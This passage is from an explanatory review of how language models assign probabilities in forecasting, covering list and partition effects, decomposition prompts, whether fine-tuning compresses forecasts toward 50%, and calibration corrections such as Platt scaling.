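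Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two open models. Kev, which does score options separately, kept the odds between the original labels nearly constant, but adding a duplicate lowered the correct label's probability by about as much as a fall from 66% to 52%. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B, read through its token probabilities, was much less stable than Jev, with typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. One small base model is weak evidence, but Jev's stability may not extend to ordinary language models.

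Including as many as 128 other questions in the same request changed Jev's average probability for the correct label by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This may be why its violations of complementarity did not shrink when Li and colleagues sent it related questions together. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option also kept the list of options from affecting the probabilities, but choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

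### Long lists and the pull toward an equal share

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the lists to as many as 255 options by adding labels from unrelated fields. The typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 changes a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. On the longest lists, the odds moved against the correct label on average, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

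Partition dependence, the pull of each option's probability toward one divided by the number of options, does not explain this well. The two padding options on a list of four received 0.2% in total. If Jev gave the same weight to an equal split on every list, the 253 padding options on the longest list should have received about 0.4% in total, but they received 6.8%.

Instead, each padding option averaged about 0.03% on every list from eight options to 255. Jev might be adding a tiny fixed amount to each option and then scaling the results to total 100%. A compressed judgment of each option would produce the same list effect, but here d would be only about 0.0003. Jev rounds to whole percentages, which could hide a somewhat stronger pull toward an equal split. But on a list of eight, a weight above 4% on the equal split would have given each padding option more than 0.5%, which rounds up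 to 1%.

Such small additions hardly change the ratio between the two leading labels, so the shifts must have another cause. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the list as a whole and that each option's score depends on the other options, but they did not test this directly.

The padding was also obviously irrelevant, whereas the diagnoses that Redelmeier and colleagues listed for doctors were plausible. A model might still lean toward equal probabilities when the listed outcomes of a real event are plausible.

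Some models favor answers near the start of a long list. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models from four families between 5 and 160 candidate answers. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose early answers. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the score of the correct answer fell much faster than that of the strongest wrong answer, and the model was less likely to find a correct answer placed late in the list.

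A pull toward equal shares can't produce these mistakes by itself, because it doesn't change which options rank as more likely. The length of the text wasn't the main cause either, since adding thousands of words of irrelevant material did not produce the same decline. On two of the tasks, combining answers from several shuffled lists of 160 options raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. These tasks have known answers, so they don't show how much a long list would distort a forecast.

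Merging options can cause errors too. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images with regrouped answer options. Asking the original question and adding up the probabilities of the options in each group gave better accuracy and Brier scores than asking the question with the regrouped options.

A search for more direct tests of the unpacking effect or of fault-tree omissions on forecasting questions found none. The closest result is from Li and colleagues, who found that naming the parts of an event slightly lowered the probability assigned to it.

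### Two routes to the same probability

A forecaster can also divide the circumstances in which an event might happen. The law of total probability says how to put the pieces back together. If exactly one of several circumstances z must hold, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z).

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives an example with two branches. Several sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year, and one of them, a newspaper, says it won't. The evidence implies a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is a careful source. The chance that the plant will close is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore

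0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A coherent forecaster who is asked directly should also answer 30.7%.

Potash gave seven models such problems, asking for the direct probability and each ingredient in separate requests. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those calculated from its ingredients by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap of 0.37 log-odds, or about 9 points near 50%. The gaps were close to zero when a synthetic problem stated every number. They were largest when the model had to interpret phrases such as "almost always correct" and connect several claims, which is closer to what forecasting requires.

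The direction of the errors varied by model. Direct answers tended to be higher than recombined ones for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and lower for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Recombining did not generally improve accuracy. The recombined answer was closer to the truth in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

However, agreement between the two routes is weak evidence about whether a forecaster compresses its probabilities. Suppose a forecaster pulls every answer about the textile plant toward 50% with a d of 0.1. The direct answer becomes 34.6% and the recombined answer 33.5%. Both are too high, but they nearly agree because the probabilities of the two branches still total 100%. The pull is easier to detect with more branches. If there are four equally likely branches and the event has a 30% chance in each, the same forecaster answers 34% directly but gets 41% by recombining.

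In Potash's test, the models' branch probabilities typically summed to within two percentage points of 100%, even though some problems had three branches. This is some evidence against strong subadditivity in these models, at least on short problems that supply the relevant information.

### Dividing a population

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to estimates about groups of people. It uses binary trees, which split a population into two groups and then keep splitting each group in two, so three rounds give eight groups. The model answers a question about each group from a written description, and the researchers combine the answers, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

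For example, suppose a model estimates that 40% of adults support a policy. When asked about two equally large age groups, it estimates 30% for the younger and 60% for the older. The group estimates average 45%, so the model's answers are inconsistent by five points.

Wolf and colleagues found such contradictions in current models across several subjects. They looked most closely at persona prompting, in which a model answers as a person of a given description. In these tests, estimates combined from subgroups often matched human data better than direct estimates for the whole population. The researchers call this pattern the macro fallacy, and it persisted when they changed the structure of the tree and the estimation task. They conclude that models contain information about subgroups that they do not reliably use when asked about the whole population.

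This seems to conflict with Potash's finding that recombining rarely helps, but the tasks differ. Potash's problems supply all the evidence, so splitting them adds no information. Describing a subgroup may prompt a model to use knowledge it would not use when asked about everyone.

When the parts are counts instead of shares, errors can build up. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of census tracts around Chicago and, separately, of the block groups within them. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for the block groups totaled 1% less than its estimate for the tract when there were two block groups, and 33% more when there were five. Only two tracts in that sample had five block groups, but a second study of 300 tracts confirmed that the excess grows with the number of parts.

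The models pulled each estimate toward a typical size, much as compression pulls a forecaster's probabilities toward 50%. Shah and colleagues note that this is sensible when a model is unsure about an area, and in most of their tests the pull was not too strong for accuracy. But it still kept the estimates for the parts from adding up to the estimate for the whole, as hedging does in the Bayesian Sampler.

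### Adding alternatives and multiplying steps

The same pull toward 50% can push a total up or down, depending on how the parts combine. Suppose an event should get 50%. It might happen in any of n equally likely ways that exclude one another, so the forecaster adds their probabilities. Or it might require n equally likely steps, so the forecaster multiplies them. With a d of 0.05, the results are:

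| Number of parts | Alternatives, added | Steps, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 47% |
| 4 | 65% | 42% |
| 8 | 85% | 34% |

If an event with a 50% chance is split into eight equally likely, mutually exclusive alternatives, each should get 6.25%. A pull toward 50% raises these estimates, so their sum is too high. The same pull has the opposite effect when the event requires eight equally likely steps, because each step should get about 92%. It lowers each estimate, and multiplying them compounds the error.

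Multiplying the forecasts for a chain of unlikely steps gives a probability that is too high, but it can still be lower than the direct forecast. For an event that should get 1%, the same forecaster answers 5.9% directly. If the event is split into two steps that should get 10% each, the forecaster gives each step 14%, and the product is 2.0%, which is closer to the correct 1%.

Chains tend to give low answers partly because of compression, but a forecaster can also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later one. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the correct product is 45%, not 25%. A chain also covers only one route to the event, so it leaves out the probability of any others. Lists of alternatives can give answers that are too high, because overlapping entries count the same outcome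 twice.

### Telling a model to break a question down

Human forecasters are often advised to divide a hard question into easier ones. Pratt and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Google's PaLM 2, on 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. One prompt told the model to identify the things that had to happen first, estimate their probabilities and use them in its forecast. With this prompt, the model's Brier score was 0.190, much worse than the 0.122 it got with a basic prompt.

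The breakdown improved the score on events that happened, from 0.341 to 0.238, but worsened it on events that did not, from 0.050 to 0.173. The square roots of these scores give the typical error, which implies that the typical forecast rose from about 42% to 51% for events that happened and from about 22% to 42% for events that did not.

The breakdown raised PaLM 2's forecasts. Multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to lower a forecast, but the prompt did not require the model to multiply anything. Asking only for a rationale before the answer also raised its forecasts. Higher forecasts scored worse because most of the events did not happen. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to events that happened and events that did not, the breakdown scored only slightly worse than the basic prompt (0.205 against 0.196).

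Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the additions most relevant here.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | | 13.4 |
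| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 | 14.7 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate, built from rough guesses about components | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

In the main analysis, only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant. A simpler analysis also found a significant benefit from starting with the base rate. All six additions moved forecasts away from 50%, but accuracy improved with only three of them.

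In a second experiment, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a prompt written by superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each was true, and settle on a final answer. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, compared with averages of about 41% to 45% for each model over all prompts. The prompt had no step for estimating how likely each statement was, or the odds of the event if it was false. Without those numbers, a model can't apply the law of total probability, and its final answer may move toward the odds it gave assuming the statements were true.

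A newer test in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) had a better result. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used this material in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. The version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data, just short of the usual 95% threshold.

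That version also had more research to draw on, most of it done two days later, so the subquestions may not explain the improvement. Bosse and colleagues split the score into calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, and a measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not. The second measure, where higher is better, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. It should have risen if the extra research had mainly supplied new facts. The gain came entirely from calibration, though the figures don't show whether the earlier forecasts had been too extreme, too cautious or too high.

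## Does preference fine-tuning cause the compression?

The usual explanation for overcautious forecasts blames the later stages of training. A base model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, and its penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Suppose that in a certain context the next word is "yes" in a fraction q of cases and "no" in the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of p has an average penalty of

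−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. This stage therefore rewards calibrated probabilities for words.

Preference fine-tuning has no such penalty. It rewards answers that people prefer, or that a separate model, called a reward model, predicts they will prefer. A rater who reads a forecast before the event can't tell whether 3% is right, but can see whether the answer sounds careful and mentions both sides. If raters favor answers that sound careful, the model will learn to write 20% instead of 3%, and 80% instead of 97%.

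### An explanation without a test

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that language models hedge toward 50%, for instance by answering 60% when the true probability is 85%. They name RLHF as the likely cause, but cite a general survey of RLHF, not a comparison of a model before and after RLHF.

Two published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 show it adjusting its forecasts. In one, o3 estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, and lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%. In the other, it estimated the chance that César Cielo's 14-year-old swimming record would stand for another month. It put the weekly chance of a new record at about 0.13%, or roughly 0.6% for the month, but lowered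 its forecast that the record would stand from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. A 3% chance of losing the record is about five times the historical rate, but the Paris Olympics fell in that month, so some increase was reasonable.

Both excerpts contain cautious language, but neither shows what caused it. OpenAI also trained o3 with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so even clear hedging would not show that RLHF was the cause.

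The need to make a model's forecasts more extreme doesn't point to RLHF either, because human forecasts can need the same correction. Alur and colleagues found that the median forecasts of human superforecasters scored best when their log-odds were multiplied by 1.72, which moves the probabilities away from fifty percent. Combined forecasts are often too cautious because each forecaster holds back for lack of information that the others have. Many AI forecasting systems also combine several forecasts, so they may be too cautious for the same reason.

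The premise about base models is also incomplete, because calibration on text does not guarantee calibrated forecasts. In the comments on dynomight's 2023 blog post, *Are language models good at making predictions?*, one reader stated the common view that base models can be perfectly calibrated and chat models are not. Another, Sune, replied that calibration on words should carry over to events only if you ask the model to continue a story many times and count the endings in which the event happens. When a base model writes "20%", its training has calibrated the chance that "20%" comes next in the text, not the chance of the event. A model that had perfectly learned how people write probabilities would reproduce their errors, including writing "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

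### Fine-tuning and overconfident answers

The best-known measurements of fine-tuning show overconfidence, the opposite of compression. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) measured the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. The model was almost perfectly calibrated before fine-tuning, with an average error of 0.007, but the error rose to 0.074 afterward.

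*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of giving each answer a probability that matches how often it is right.

A little algebra shows how strong this effect can be. Preference fine-tuning commonly maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. With two possible answers, A and B, the best solution is

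new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (reward of A − reward of B)/β.

Suppose A is right 60% of the time, and the base model gives it a token probability of 60%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With a β of 0.05, this difference of 0.2 adds 4 to the log-odds of A, which raises its token probability from 60% to about 99%. The model now almost always gives the better answer, which is what most users want. But the 99% only measures how often the model will choose A, which is still right 60% of the time.

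A stated probability can avoid this problem, because a model that always chooses A can still write that A has a 60% chance. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, after a simple statistical adjustment, was generally better calibrated than token probabilities, often with less than half the calibration error.

Preference training may not be the main source of the damage to token probabilities. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example answers, harmed calibration significantly, while RLHF afterward had little further effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and fine-tuned versions of six open models on exam questions. The average calibration error was 0.06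 for the base versions and 0.19 for the fine-tuned ones, which rose to 0.22 with the chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. These comparisons cover all of fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the increase came from preference training.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They compared each of two small open models that had only supervised fine-tuning with a version that also had preference training. One version was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and the other with DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The supervised models used a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned models gave mostly high ones.

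The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set, where people had preferred one answer in each pair, and attached a random confidence rating to each answer. When two copies of the same answer had different ratings, one high (7 to 10) and one low (0 to 3), the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

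They also changed the rewards to see whether confidence would follow. One method retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Another left the reward model alone and adjusted each reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, and s is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence thus earns a bonus on an above-average answer and a penalty on a below-average one. Both methods gave lower calibration errors than ordinary PPO. On a set of math problems, retraining the reward model cut one model's error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Because the researchers changed only the rewards, this is good evidence that ordinary rewards had contributed to the overconfidence.

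Newer models still tend to state high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models' confidence ratings fall in a narrow, high range whether their answers are right or wrong.

None of this directly contradicts the claim about hedging, because Leng and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their own answers, not how likely a future event was. They note that reward model training data rarely includes requests for confidence. The preference for high confidence ratings must therefore have come from other features of the answers that raters liked, and it is hard to guess how a reward model would score "3%" against "20%" at the end of a forecast.

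### Own answers and outside events

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident in its answers and still pull its forecasts toward fifty percent. A hypothetical model can give one of two numbers when asked how confident it is in an answer, and one of two when asked for a forecast. Raters prefer the more confident number for answers and the more cautious one for forecasts, and in both cases training multiplies the odds that the model gives the preferred number by nine.

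| Question | Before training | Average | After training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sure are you that your answer is right? | 60% half the time, 90% half the time | 75% | 60% one time in ten, 90% nine times in ten | 87% |
| How likely is this event? | 5% nine times in ten, 30% one time in ten | 7.5% | 5% half the time, 30% half the time | 17.5% |

If the model's answers are right 75% of the time and the unlikely events happen 7.5% of the time, its average probabilities for both were correct before training. After training, it is overconfident about its answers, and its forecasts for unlikely events are too close to 50%. A matching preference for 70% over 95% would lower its average forecast for likely events from 92.5% to 82.5%.

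For a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer should agree with the probability it gives the event. A model that predicts "no" and is 87% sure of its answer should give the event a 13% chance. If fine-tuning makes the two disagree, a model might be 95% sure of "no" in one conversation and give the event an 18% chance in another. This would be easy to test by asking a model, for the same events, both how sure it is of its answer and how likely the event is.

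Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related inconsistency in fine-tuned models. They showed each model a question with an answer attributed either to the model or to the user. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it was attributed to them, depending on the measure of confidence. So we can't assume that a finding about models' confidence in their own answers also applies to their confidence about outside events.

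But the distinction doesn't explain everything. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on outcomes that were uncertain given the evidence and weren't the model's own answers. Each model was given descriptions of real respondents to a US Census survey, with features such as age and sex, and asked, for example, whether each person's income was above $50,000. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so a calibrated model should often be unsure.

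In Cruz and colleagues' study, the base models' token probabilities overstated the uncertainty, so on two-way questions they were too close to 50%. The compression was therefore there before fine-tuning, which made the token probabilities too extreme instead. The algebra above predicts that change, since a model rewarded for picking the more likely option will pick it nearly every time. The fine-tuned models were much better calibrated when asked to give a number.

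Fine-tuned models can also be overconfident when they state probabilities of future events. dynomight asked GPT-4 about 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold. Events it put at 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened about 60% to 75% of the time. These figures imply a slope of about 0.45, whereas compression would give a slope above 1. Many of the questions were jokes or concerned strangers' personal plans, so nobody could have forecast them well. But a model that hedges should have stayed near 50% on those questions. GPT-4 did worst on the personal questions and was well calibrated on sports.

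### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, made the largest comparison of stated probabilities before and after fine-tuning. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked in separate requests how likely the student was to pass and how likely not to pass. Their measure, called skew, is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

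with both probabilities in percent. This is the total for an event and its negation, minus 100. Of 16 current models, 14 had a positive skew, up to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, −5.1 and −7.7.

A positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as optimism, is better described as a tendency to favor whichever outcome the question names. The formula doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so swapping the two probabilities gives the same skew. An optimistic model that gave success 70% and failure 30%, when both should have been 50%, would have a skew of zero. The paper's breakdown for GPT-5.4-mini fits this reading, with averages of about 57% for success and 56% for failure.

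The study also covers 11 pairs of base and chat models. Each skew is the total probability, in percent, given to an event and its negation, minus 100.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% |
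| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0% | 105.2% |

Fine-tuning lowered the total in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama call this an alignment effect and suggest, without testing it, that it reflects differences in what each company rewards. Some of the base model figures are less reliable because only about 60% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models, and 11% of those from the Mistral base model, were in a usable format.

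The table is stronger evidence against the idea that base models start out with sound probabilities. Their totals missed 100% by an average of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the chat models. Fine-tuning changed the direction of the errors more than their size.

These results can't show whether fine-tuning causes compression, because a pull toward 50% leaves the total at 100%. The models also had instructions not to hedge, and the analysis left out answers of exactly 50%, which made up 2% to 30% of each main model's answers.

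Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' exam data give rough evidence on a larger partition. They asked models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, and since exactly one option is right, the answers should average 25%. The calibration error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the fine-tuned models in chat format. If nearly all the errors were too high, the average answers were about 64% and 86%, and the four options totaled about 260% and 340%. A pull toward 50% alone can't raise the total above 200%, so the base models must also have tended to accept whatever answer they were shown, and fine-tuning seems to have strengthened that tendency.

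### Model size and fine-tuning in numeric forecasts

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of model size. It introduced ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark in which models predict later stages of simulated strategy games. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but did worse on numeric questions about the same games at the longest horizon. On those numeric questions, the more capable models raised the top of their forecast range to follow growth that later broke down.

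To compare the effects of size and fine-tuning, the researchers used simulated epidemics instead of games. They gave the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B the first 60 values of each series, a period when cases grew exponentially. The models continued the list ten times, and the input didn't mention that an intervention would soon bring cases down. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numeric forecasts by summing the squared error over all thresholds.

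At 210 steps ahead, fine-tuning made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series for the 70B model and 63% for the 405B model. For the typical series, it raised the 70B model's error by 19% but multiplied the 405B model's by 34. The larger base model also did worse than the smaller one. When the series showed steady linear growth instead of an epidemic, fine-tuning made almost no difference, and the error did not increase tenfold on any series.

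If fine-tuning mainly taught models to give moderate answers, it should not have produced huge overshoots. But the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned models were too certain, since ten wildly different continuations can also score very badly. The input was also unusual for these models, because it contained only numbers, with no instructions or chat formatting. Merrill and colleagues note that their comparison combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and other changes, and that Meta has not released the intermediate versions.

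### Confidence inside the model

A model might hold a well-calibrated estimate internally but learn to report a different one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such a gap with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. It answers open questions about future events, such as which organization will do something, and states the probability that its answer is right.

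The probe's average calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Answers given a probability of 75% were right 44% of the time, and those given 93% were right 70% of the time. The difference in error was larger for two general-purpose models. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the error was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for the stated probabilities, and in GLM-4.5-Air it was 0.102 and 0.255.

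This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the probes were trained on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. A correction formula fitted to the stated probabilities would have had the same advantage. In Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In GLM-4.5-Air it was better, which suggests that this model's activations contain information missing from its stated probabilities. Either way, the errors are toward overconfidence, and they again concern the model's own answers.

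The study also casts doubt on using excerpts of written reasoning as evidence of hedging. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning first, its stated confidence was almost the same. In a separate test on the smaller model, they removed single news articles from the prompt. In 23% of the removals that clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning changed no more than it would through ordinary random variation. A sentence about lowering a forecast from 98% to 97% may therefore not explain the final number.

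### The missing experiment

A direct test would put the same questions to four versions of one model: the base model, the version after supervised training, the version after preference training, and the version after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The Tülu 3 models are suitable because the Allen Institute for AI has published them at each stage after the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1.

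The questions should concern events after the training data ended, and each should come with the same news articles for every version. Researchers would ask separately about an event, its negation, and each outcome in partitions of four and ten. They could then use the summed probabilities to distinguish a pull toward 50% from a lean toward Yes, and the outcomes to estimate the slope.

| Explanation | Event and negation | Four outcomes | Slope |
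|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training pulls forecasts toward 50% | Stays near 100% | Rises at the preference stage | Rises above 1 at the preference stage |
| The base model already has the pull | Near 100% | Above 100% from the start | Above 1 from the start |
| Preference training adds a lean toward Yes | Rises above 100% | Rises above 100% | Little change |
| Preference training makes forecasts too extreme | Stays near 100% | Falls, possibly below 100% | Falls below 1 |

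If preference training raised d, the strength of the pull, from 0.02 to 0.10, the total probability for four outcomes would rise from 104% to 120%. A few hundred partitions should be enough to detect that change before any events resolve.

Base models often fail to follow instructions, so every version's prompt should include the same worked examples. The fine-tuned versions should be tested both with and without the chat format, since the format alone changes calibration. Researchers should record token probabilities and stated probabilities separately. For the base model, they could add Sune's method of sampling many continuations of a news story and counting how often the event happens in them. This is the fairest test of whether predicting text produces calibrated forecasts.

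The reasoning-trained version should be compared separately because reasoning training may push forecasts away from fifty percent. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a standard method, applied to forecasting questions, can make a model extremely overconfident. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that supervised training, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own output, each affect confidence differently. If preference training pulls forecasts toward fifty percent and reasoning training pushes them away, the effects could cancel out, and comparing only the base model with the finished product could show no change.

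Even if compression jumped at the preference stage, that would not show which part of the training caused it. To find out, researchers could repeat Leng and colleagues' intervention with forecasts. They would train two copies of the same supervised model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model whose scores don't depend on the stated probability, and see whether the first copy's forecasts end up closer to 50%. A much simpler first step, which needs no training, would be to give existing reward models several copies of the same written forecast, ending in 3%, 20% or 50%, and see which copy gets the highest score.

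## Can the biases be corrected?

A bias can be corrected without knowing its cause. If past forecasts were too close to 50%, a formula can move new ones further from 50%. If the probabilities for a set of outcomes total 120%, another formula can reduce them so that they total 100%. But a correction that improves one forecaster's predictions can make another's worse, and probabilities that total 100% can still be wrong.

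### Platt scaling and extremizing

The usual correction for compression is Platt scaling, which turns a forecast p into a new forecast p′ by the rule

logit(p′) = a·logit(p) + b,

where logit is another name for log-odds. This is the line from the slope test, with a as the slope and b as the constant. The multiplier a moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1. The constant b corrects a lean toward Yes or No. For example, a b of −0.69 halves the odds of every event, so 50% becomes 33%.

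Extremizing is Platt scaling with a above 1 and b equal to 0. Without logarithms, the rule is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Setting a = √3 (about 1.73) moves 20% to about 8% and 80% to about 92%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Another common way to extremize a group's forecasts is to average their log-odds and multiply the average by a constant. Alur and colleagues show that this is also Platt scaling of the averaged log-odds.

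Moving a forecast improves its expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. The √3 rule moves a forecast of 20% to 8.3%. The midpoint is about 14%, so the rule helps only if events forecast at 20% happen less than about 14% of the time. By the same calculation, for forecasts between 5% and 95%, the rule helps only if the forecaster's slope is above roughly 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the forecast. A forecaster with a slope of 1.1 is slightly too cautious, but the rule would make its score worse.

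The AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's forecasting system, uses this rule as its last step. Before that, ten agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervisor model runs more searches to settle their disagreements. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and extremizing with √3 improved it to 0.1076. The full system's reported score is also 0.1076, so the supervisor may account for part of the gain.

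Alur and colleagues set a to √3, a value from earlier work on combining forecasts, to avoid fitting it to the questions they were testing. When they fitted the correction to those questions, leaving out one at a time, the score was 0.1071. When they fitted it to Halawi and colleagues' older questions instead, the score was 0.1104, and the gain was a little over half that of the fixed rule. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, kept even less of its benefit when fitted to the older questions, scoring 0.1134 compared with 0.1097 when fitted to the test questions.

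Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024, so these results provide little evidence about whether the rule is right near 0% and 100%. Alur and colleagues also tried changing the prompt to reduce hedging, but found this largely ineffective.

Metaculus fitted both a and b to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. It found gains of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The bots had leaned toward Yes in an earlier contest, so b may have mattered as much as a. Some bots probably needed their forecasts moved toward fifty percent rather than extremized. In Metaculus's fall 2025 survey of bot builders, prize winners who limited how high and low their bots' forecasts could go tended to score higher than the other winners.

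### A correction that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every forecast of 20%, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small language model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. It takes the question and another model's forecast, and returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures the calibrator's uncertainty.

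The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. It learned from the outcomes and from either the distribution of human forecasts on each question or the movement of the market price over time. The main test used 1,614 later questions from the same two sites, and a second test used 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table gives Brier scores.

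| Model and questions | Raw forecasts | Platt scaling | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, main test | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-32B, main test | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

The raw forecasts in this study were too far from 50%, so extremizing them would probably have made them worse. Dai and colleagues' version of Platt scaling differs slightly from the one above because it multiplies the probability instead of its log-odds.

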